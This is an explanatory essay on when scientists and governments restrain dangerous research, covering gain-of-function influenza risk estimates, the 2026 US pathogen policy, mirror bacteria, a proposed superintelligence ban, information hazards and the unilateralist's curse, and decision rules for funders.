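In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause did not cover developing vaccines or monitoring natural viruses. NIH eventually counted 21 affected projects and exempted 10 of them. Michael Imperiale, who had served on the advisory board, and Arturo Casadevall still complained of the pause's "vagueness and costs" in a submission included in NIH's *Gain of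 Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022).

The US government ended the pause in December 2017 and began requiring each project to pass an individual review before it could go ahead. By 2019 it had approved new influenza work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka, so the pause had delayed this research by several years.

### How likely is an escape?

The main disagreement was about the chance that one of these viruses would escape and start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and offered a rough calculation of what each year of work in one laboratory might cost:

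expected deaths = chance of an infected worker × chance that the infection spreads worldwide × deaths in the pandemic

American laboratories with fairly strict safety measures reported four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent a year for each laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated a 5 to 60 percent chance that one infection with a contagious new flu virus would lead to a pandemic. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance per year that a laboratory working with such a virus would cause a pandemic.

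Past flu pandemics had infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's people. If the new virus spread as widely and killed 1 to 60 percent of those it infected, a pandemic would cause 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The original article gave lower totals by mistake, which *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected. The expected toll was therefore 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths for each year of work in each laboratory. Most of this range comes from not knowing how deadly the virus would be in people.

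Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same accident reports but adjusted them for conditions in his own laboratory. He concluded that it would cause an outbreak far less often than once in 33 billion years. The difference between the two estimates is a factor of about 40 million. It comes from these changes, multiplied together:

| What Fouchier changed | How much it lowers the risk |
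|---|---|
| Counted only infections with viruses, and only his ten workers | About 14 times |
| Allowed for better equipment and training | 10 times |
| Assumed that vaccines and drugs would usually prevent infection | About 14 times |
| Assumed that infected workers would give off less virus | 100 times |
| Assumed that quarantine would keep them away from others | 100 times |
| Assumed that the virus would spread less easily than ordinary flu | 2 times |

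The two factors of 100 matter most. Without them, his result would be once in about 3 million years instead of once in 33 billion. Removing the adjustments for equipment, vaccines and drugs too would make it once in about 23,000 years.

In their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to nearly every change. None of the four infected workers had caught a virus, but no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15 percent a year, which is hardly lower than their 0.2 percent. They called the factor of 10 for equipment arbitrary. Many of the workers in the accident reports already had vaccines and drugs, so adjusting for these counted the same protection twice. They thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times.

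Their best argument was that some accidents bypass all the precautions at once. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), workers had sent dangerous material to less secure laboratories because they thought it was harmless. If the material had been an altered virus, nobody in those laboratories would have been vaccinated against it or quarantined. If the chance of an infection through such a mistake is one in 10,000 a year, and the chance that it then spreads worldwide is 5 percent, the yearly risk of a pandemic is one in 200,000, however good the original laboratory's equipment is. That is about 165,000 times Fouchier's estimate. If such a pandemic killed 20 million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year.

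Other estimates were also much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, estimated the pandemic risk from one laboratory at about 0.003 percent a year. Fouchier replied that Klotz had not explained how to adjust for his safety measures. The government also paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for a detailed assessment. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the chance of an accident in all such American research causing a pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 percent a year, and thought deliberate misuse was about as serious a risk. Because Gryphon's range covers the whole country, it implies a lower risk per laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but it is still far above one in billions.

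Fouchier also argued that nature was a much greater threat, since flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years. But that would justify the research only if the research prevented more harm than it risked. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure, ten laboratories would add 0.1 percentage points to a natural pandemic risk of about 3.3 percent a year. If both kinds of pandemic were equally deadly, the research would have to prevent about one natural pandemic in 33 to offset that added risk. It would have to prevent more if an altered virus were deadlier, and most natural flu pandemics of the past century killed far fewer than 20 million people.

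There was little evidence that the research could prevent a pandemic. The CDC had sent teams to Cambodia partly because viruses there carried mutations seen in these experiments, but nobody could tell whether this had helped. Scientists had never identified a pandemic flu strain in advance, and the strain that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked a mutation they had treated as a warning sign. Fouchier defended the experiments by arguing that viruses adapted to laboratory animals are unlikely to spread among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that if he was right, the experiments were safer but also a worse guide to which natural viruses are dangerous.

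*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) proposed judging these experiments by a rule from medical ethics, which allows experiments that endanger lives only if no safer method would bring the same benefits. That seems a better test than asking whether the work is useful at all. Money not spent on altered viruses can fund vaccines or other influenza research, and those might also lead to unexpected discoveries.

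### From a pause to a ban

Covid-19 made the dispute much more bitter, because some people suspected the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, where scientists had used some American funding to alter bat viruses. In May 2024 the US government issued rules that required special review for more experiments (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). In May 2025, just as those rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (work that makes a pathogen more dangerous) and to write a stricter policy within 120 days.

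The suspension affected 40 projects, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually curable but still kills more than a million people a year. If the suspended work would eventually have reduced those deaths by half a percent, delaying it by a year would lead to about 6,000 more deaths. The half a percent is hypothetical, but 6,000 is three times the lower estimate of the expected deaths from a year of altering flu viruses in one laboratory.

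The new policy, *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), came more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for experiments that could have serious consequences for society and that fall into any of seven categories, such as making a pathogen more contagious, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. Unlike earlier rules, it applies to every pathogen. An independent board will review borderline projects and aim to decide within 90 days. Scientists who fail to recognize and report prohibited work could lose federal funding for up to five years.

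Agencies have until January 2027 to explain how they will apply the policy, and the 2025 suspension continues until they have done so and the review process exists. The policy also leaves large gaps, since it doesn't prohibit most work done only on computers, and the government would need a new law to stop privately funded research. In mid-November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) was still pointing out the need for such a law.

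Reactions were mixed even among people who wanted stricter rules. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed an end to experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Lipsitch thought officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told reporters, in an account carried by Huxiu, that the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases. The tuberculosis projects give the critics' worry some support. The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus, so most scientists could tell whether it applied to them, but under the new policy they have to guess which consequences for society a reviewer will consider serious.

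### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from one form and their DNA from the other. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. In December 2024 the biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in the journal Science that such an organism might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, because these recognize germs partly by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognize it either, so it could spread through the environment largely unchecked.

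Adamala and colleagues thought that building a mirror organism would take at least a decade, and recommended that nobody try and that funders refuse to pay for it. Some of them, including Adamala, had previously worked toward creating one. In 2025, many participants at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a call not to create mirror life. The American policy of 2026 prohibits research to create mirror organisms, though Huxiu reports that no government had yet passed a law against creating them.

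Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in Nature in 2025 that mirror cells were still a distant prospect and that fear of them shouldn't stop research on mirror-image molecules. Such molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can make the smaller ones without any living mirror organism, so a ban on the organism need not deprive patients of many drugs. It is harder to agree on whether to restrict work on a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, because a working version would make drug production easier but would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror bacterium.

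Unlike Szilard, who tried to hide a danger, Adamala and colleagues publicized one. Publicizing it was probably right in this case, because nobody could exploit the idea soon and a single funder could break an agreement. But the restraint hasn't faced a serious test, because so far scientists have only had to give up something that none of them could do.

### When does restraint hold?

| Case | Who acted | What stopped | For how long | Did the work continue elsewhere? |
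|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1940 | Physicists and journal editors | Publication | Until 1945 | Yes, in secret and in several countries |
| Genetic engineering, 1974 | Biologists | Some experiments | About seven months, followed by rules | No known case during the moratorium |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Influenza researchers | Some experiments | A year | Little sign of it |
| Flu, SARS and MERS, 2014 | US government | New federal funding | Three years | Other funders were free to continue |
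| Dangerous pathogen research, 2025 | US government | Federal funding | Still in force | Private and foreign funders are free to continue |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Scientists, followed by some funders | Plans to build them | Still in force | None known |

Restraint was easiest when few groups could do the work. In 1939 Szilard needed only a handful of laboratories to agree, and he still failed because one would not. An agreement among thousands of laboratories is much more likely to fail. Most geneticists thought it was too early to edit the genes of human embryos and let them develop into babies, but in 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, which came too late to prevent the births but may have deterred others.

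Restraint was also easier when scientists had little to gain soon from the research or could get the same benefits another way. Joliot would have had to delay his work on nuclear power. Few scientists' careers depend on creating a living mirror bacterium. Genentech's synthetic DNA let biologists make insulin despite the strict rules on recombinant DNA. Tuberculosis researchers who study the pathogen itself have no such substitute.

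Agreement among scientists mattered more than any formal power to punish. Berg had no authority over other laboratories, but most of the people who could have broken the moratorium thought it was reasonable. The influenza researchers agreed to pause their work but did not agree on whether it was too dangerous, so they resumed it. Lipsitch observed in Scientific American that the United States was a major funder of this research but not the only one. Fouchier, for example, also received money from the European Union.

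Restraint depends on being able to see what others are doing. Seismographs can detect a nuclear test on the other side of the world, but a biological weapons plant can look much like a vaccine factory. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them but had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union then expanded its program and used the new genetic engineering in it, while biologists elsewhere were adopting the Asilomar rules. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

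The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, the largest in history, is the strongest evidence against relying on restraint. The Biological Weapons Convention didn't stop it and may have made other countries less watchful. The treaty did make such weapons shameful enough that governments had to hide them, and secrecy makes it harder to recruit scientists, test weapons and share what they learn. But when honest scientists follow a rule that a secret program ignores, they can end up knowing less about how to protect people.

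Six cases are too few to establish which conditions matter most, especially because the conditions tend to occur together. Scientists agree most readily to give up work that few of them can do and that promises them little. The cases are also not a fair sample, because people remember public disputes but nobody keeps a list of the experiments that scientists quietly decided against.

### A ban on superintelligence

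Proposals to restrain AI have so far not stopped any AI development. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking companies to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no leading company paused. In October 2025 a statement whose signers included Geoffrey Hinton called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe.

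In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee the field.

Some of the conditions for restraint are present in AI. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable systems, and they need specialized chips and enormous data centers, which are difficult to hide. But the near-term benefits are far larger than in any of the earlier cases. More than a billion people already use AI, and the companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year from it. AI built for a single purpose, such as designing drugs, could provide some of those benefits but not all. Experts also disagree about the danger far more than biologists did in 1974.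 And an American law wouldn't bind companies in China, so opponents of such a law can argue, as Joliot did, that there is no point in stopping if others won't.

The bill has the same weakness as the new rules on pathogens. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. That month Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), a priority for the next Congress. This ban would affect ordinary users less but would be harder to enforce. Inspectors can see a data center from the outside, but not whether the AI running in it is designing its successor.

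## How should funders and scientists decide which knowledge to pursue?

Funders and scientists shape research long before any government considers a ban, because they choose what to pay for, work on and publish. Clancy recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with separate tools for each. A funder might pay for better peer review to speed up science and for better disease detection to make people safer. When judging the peer review grant, it could usually ignore the effect of faster science on biological risk.

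### Separate tools for speed and safety

Clancy compares this to mainstream climate policy. A government can cut taxes to help the economy grow and subsidize renewable energy to reduce emissions. Supporters of degrowth want slower growth because they think these goals can't be pursued separately. Economists generally prefer a separate tool for each problem. Shrinking the economy would reduce emissions, but it would also leave less money for hospitals and schools.

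Clancy's numbers support his advice. In his model, giving up a year of science avoids a year of extra danger, which accounts for about 2 percent of the total risk of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100, on either the superforecasters' or the experts' forecasts. If funders instead moved 1 percent of a year's science budget, or about $3.6 billion, into protection, they would lose only about a hundredth as much in other discoveries. This would reduce risk more, relative to the discoveries lost, if it removed more than 0.02 percent of the total risk.

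But this works only if someone pays for the protection and the protection is effective. Clancy accepts that his advice depends on having suitable tools, and he would put more effort into speed than safety. He makes an exception for fields where the risk is unusually obvious, such as research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

Others want risk to be part of every funding decision. The American policy of July 2026 comes close to this in biology. Institutions that receive federal money must check all their proposed and ongoing life-science research, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. The *Bio Funders Compact* (2024), a voluntary pledge from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggests reviewing only proposals that involve highly contagious and deadly agents or could produce them. Funders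 who sign also promise to check later whether scientists are working safely, according to CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding*.

Reviewing every proposal in full can make reviewers too cautious. Under the American policy, a university that wrongly certifies a project could lose its funding or face a fraud claim, while one that blocks a useful project faces no penalty. Huxiu reports that the 2025 suspension had already stopped some antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen. A quick look at every proposal, followed by a full review of the few that raise concerns, would probably catch most of the obvious dangers while burdening research much less.

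Clancy's advice and the case for reviewing projects partly apply to different decisions. A funder can assess a single project by reading its grant proposal, but nobody can list all the experiments that a reform of peer review will speed up.

Compulsory insurance could make laboratories take risk into account without anyone reviewing each decision, much as a carbon tax does for polluters. Suppose every laboratory had to insure itself against starting a pandemic, with an annual premium of $1 million for each death its work was expected to cause that year. A laboratory that altered flu viruses would owe $2 billion a year on Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, but less than $1,000 on Fouchier's. An insurer would have a strong reason to find out which estimate was closer to the truth. However, Sundaram points out that no insurer could pay out if humanity went extinct.

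### Weighing one project

A funder can judge a single project with four numbers. Let *t* be the number of years by which the project brings its results forward, and *b* the number of deaths those results prevent each year. Let *r* be the expected number of deaths each year from the danger the project creates, and *s* the total number of deaths prevented by any protection it provides. The project does more good than harm if

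*t* × (*b* − *r*) + *s* > 0

The rule assumes that somebody else would eventually make the same discovery, so the project adds danger only during the years before they would have made it. If nobody else would ever make it, *t* could be very large.

The numbers in the next table are invented. A hypothetical project would make a new drug available two years early, but it would also reveal a technique that someone could use to start a pandemic that kills 80 million people. Researchers would also learn how to make a better vaccine.

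| | Original project | Twice the risk | Safer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years gained | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Deaths the drug prevents each year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Added yearly chance of a pandemic | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Expected pandemic deaths each year | 800 | 1,600 | 160 |
| Deaths the vaccine prevents | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Net lives saved | 700 | −900 | 1,560 |

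The original project passes, but it would fail if the risk were doubled. No one could reliably tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 50,000, so the calculation can't settle whether to fund the project as it stands. Rozell (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, warns against treating such calculations as final decisions. He argues that no way of valuing research is both quantitative and comprehensive, and that analysts make value judgments throughout a risk assessment, often without noticing.

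Rozell would use the calculation to look for a safer way of doing the research. In the last column, the scientists work with a harmless relative of the virus, which takes six months longer but cuts the risk to a tenth of that in the second column. The safer design is better than the original project even at the lower estimate of the original risk, so the funder doesn't need to know which estimate was right.

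Under this rule, if a project offers no protection, *t* affects how much good or harm it does, but not which is greater. If it does offer protection, a short head start can be better than a long one. For example, the project in the second column would pass if it brought the drug and the danger forward by less than six months and still produced the vaccine.

A project that passes may still be a poor use of money. If the same grant could save 1,000 lives in a field with no such danger, the funder should choose that field instead.

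### Choices short of a ban

A funder that refuses to support a project as proposed delays the work until somebody else pays for it, which may take a month or decades. Refusing is most useful when few others have the money or skill to do the work.

Funders can also change the order of the work. They might pay for a vaccine first and release money for riskier experiments only once the vaccine works. If it never does, they can stop before anyone has created the danger. But researchers may need the results of the riskier experiments to develop the vaccine.

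Once the work is done, scientists can publish the general result and leave out the details, or share them only with people who need them. In 2003 a group of scientific journals agreed to look out for papers that were especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on them.

Screening access is a less drastic step. Database managers might release sensitive genetic data only to scientists whose identity and purpose they had checked, and companies might run the same checks before selling certain equipment. This keeps out most strangers, but not a trusted insider such as the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

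Currie argues in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* that science rewards researchers for taking small steps from what they already know, while defending against unprecedented dangers requires much more distant ideas. Funders who support only projects that reviewers expect to succeed may therefore miss the best defenses against these dangers.

### When true information is dangerous

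Deciding what to publish means judging how the information could do harm. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguishes many types of information hazard, three of which matter most for research:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A capable team may be able to work out the rest, and merely learning that something is possible can encourage it to try.
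- An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many publicly known facts is the most dangerous.

Each type needs a different response. Removing the methods from a paper reduces a data hazard but does little about an idea hazard. Before advisers suggested removing the methods from the bird flu papers, Fouchier had already told a conference that the virus could be made to spread between mammals. Attention hazards are a problem for people who study catastrophes, because a public list of society's worst weaknesses could also help an attacker choose a target.

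Secrecy can backfire too. When the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former intelligence officer, it became a bestseller. Bostrom also quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's warning that people with access to secrets gain power from them, and so have a selfish reason to call more things dangerous. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of sharing far outweigh the harm. When the danger comes from people knowing only part of the truth, telling them more may be the best response.

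A country can even harm itself by discovering too much. Suppose it can keep only its latest generation of weapons secret. If it invents new generations faster, its enemies copy them faster, so both sides get deadlier weapons and the gap between them stays the same. Bostrom concludes that a country with a large lead may be safer if it advances only fast enough to keep an acceptable lead.

### The most optimistic person decides

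When many well-meaning people can each release dangerous information, it is likely to get out, because its release depends on the highest estimate of the benefits in the group, not the average. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose that publishing a discovery would do harm, with a value of −1. Each scientist estimates this value with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About 16 percent of scientists will wrongly think that publishing would do good. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes grows quickly with the number of scientists.

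| Scientists who could publish | Chance of publication if each decides alone | Chance of publication by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 11 | 85% | 0.4% |

A vote among scientists helps because their mistakes tend to cancel out. It would help less if they had all read the same misleading paper, because they would then tend to make the same mistake.

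Scientists who can't safely consult each other can still protect against the unilateralist's curse by publishing only if the benefits look large. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when four people could act, and good and bad ideas are equally common, each should publish only if they estimate the value of doing so at above 1, instead of above 0. In their example, this lowers the chance of a harmful publication from 50 percent to 9 percent. But it also raises the chance that nobody publishes an idea worth +1 from almost zero to 6 percent.

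The curse also works in reverse when any one reviewer can block a project. If a university, a funding agency and an independent board each have a veto, and all make errors of the same size, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will block a project worth +1. With a single reviewer, the chance is 16 percent. Adding vetoes therefore isn't always more careful, since it stops more harmful projects but also blocks more good ones.

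Many people could have released rabbits in Australia, but it took only one to start an infestation. Thomas Austin, a landowner, released some in 1859, thinking a few would do little harm, and they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s an American magazine, the Progressive, figured out how the hydrogen bomb works and published the explanation, which every government that knew it had kept secret. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy was making the Cold War worse.

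The best objection is that science and politics have often advanced because someone defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this point about history. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that scholars were once too obedient, so some rashness helped. Today scientists win prizes for being first and original, so they may no longer be too cautious.

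History is also a better guide to ordinary disagreements than to whether scientists should publish dangerous details. They can usually publish a discovery a year later if they were wrong to withhold it, but they can't undo its publication.

### Who should decide?

Some scientists have argued that they should be free to study any subject. In 1947 the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that artificial limits on subject matter were "unthinkable", because understanding nature requires people's full abilities. On this view, politicians or ethicists can worry about how others use the results.

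The philosopher Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, rejects this. People do not value truth above everything else, since they do not let scientists test chemicals on children. She holds scientists to the same standards as everyone else. Someone who sets fire to a dry field knowing that the fire could spread is reckless, and someone who does it without considering that risk is negligent. A scientist can likewise be reckless or negligent without intending harm.

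This standard covers only what a reasonable colleague would have foreseen. The chemists who split the uranium atom in 1938 were not negligent, because nobody expected the result. The drug researchers whose software generated poisons in 2022 hadn't considered misuse, but someone who builds similar software today has less excuse.

Douglas thinks scientists must either accept responsibility for the consequences of their research or lose much of their independence. If they left the consequences entirely to someone else, that person would have to follow the work at every stage and have the power to change it. But she thinks banning research outright is rarely justified, because nobody can be sure what it will find and there are usually other ways to reduce the harm. Politi, in *The collective responsibilities of science*, adds that individual scientists may have no guidance on how to balance knowledge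 against society's needs, and says the scientific community should share out these duties.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that there is sometimes no right to free inquiry. His main example is research into whether a disadvantaged group is naturally less suited to certain jobs. If many people are already prejudiced, they will treat even evenly balanced evidence as near proof that the group is inferior, and governments may stop helping its members. If the evidence favors equality, little will change. Because the group can lose a great deal and gain almost nothing, Kitcher concludes that scientists ought not to do the research.

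He still opposes a ban, because people would assume that officials were hiding an unwelcome truth, and he doubts that withdrawing public money would work much better. This problem is less serious for a ban on weapons research, which might attract attention but would not confirm a prejudice. His point about fairness applies to both kinds of research. People in countries with few hospitals would probably suffer most from a pandemic that began in a rich country's laboratory, even though they had no say in the research.

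Kitcher would set the limits through "well-ordered science", which *Science and the Common Good* (2002) describes as science whose agenda and uses the public controls, guided by democratic deliberation. The deliberation is hypothetical, based on what citizens would agree on if scientists had taught them the relevant facts and they took each other's needs seriously. According to *Science's Social Responsibility* in Issues in Science and Technology, these citizens would decide how to divide resources among projects and what moral limits to set.

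This ideal is hard to apply, because nobody can observe what ideal citizens would decide. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that Kitcher's case for judging science by what such citizens would decide fails. Relying on real voters instead has its own problems. In Kitcher's example, the research is harmful because the public is prejudiced, and a prejudiced majority might vote to fund it. Voters in one country would also be choosing risks for everyone else. And a full public debate about a dangerous experiment could reveal the information that people wanted to protect.

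Bostrom thinks scientists are very likely to overrate their own fields, so outsiders should help decide which research deserves support. But officials may call research dangerous because it embarrasses them. Bostrom suggests that the strongest reason for almost unlimited free inquiry may be that the habit of seeking and reporting the truth is fragile, and each convenient exception makes the next one easier. The risk of censorship is smaller if officials have to give reasons for restrictions, scientists can appeal to someone independent, and restrictions expire unless renewed.

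### Expected value or precaution?

Funders and scientists also need a rule for dangers that nobody can measure well. One option is the expected-value rule from the drug example. Another is the precautionary principle, which usually means that people shouldn't wait for proof of serious harm before guarding against it. Sundaram describes the pause in genetic engineering before Asilomar as almost a textbook case of this principle.

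The two rules often agree when waiting can reveal more about the risk. Suppose the drug project is equally likely to carry the original risk or twice that risk. Going ahead at once would lose 100 lives on average. Now suppose a six-month study could show which risk is the true one. If it was the lower one, the funder would go ahead and save 600 lives, slightly fewer than without the delay. If it was the higher one, the funder would refuse. The average gain is 300 lives, so a short pause is best even for someone who only wants to maximize expected value.

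The rules give different answers when there is a tiny chance of extinction. Suppose one in 1,000 of the pandemics in the original example would end humanity. The project would then add a one-in-50-million chance of extinction over the two years. If we count only people alive today, that adds 160 expected deaths and the project still passes. But if we use Bostrom's figure of 10 million billion future lives, the expected loss is 200 million lives, which far outweighs the drug's benefit. The project would pass again if the vaccine lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 50 million. The decision would then depend on which of two tiny probabilities was larger, and no one can measure either.

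A strict precautionary rule would refuse any project that might cause a global catastrophe, without weighing its benefits. But refusing a vaccine project might also lead to a catastrophe, so the rule could forbid both funding the project and refusing it. A more workable version would limit how much risk research may add, whatever its benefits. The limit would have to cover all projects together, because many tiny risks can add up to a large one.

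Any such limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and officials would still need to estimate each project's risk. They should also count the danger that a project removes, or the limit would block some of the best protective research. But with a fixed total, scientists who wanted approval for another dangerous experiment would have to make it safer or persuade others to give up some of theirs.
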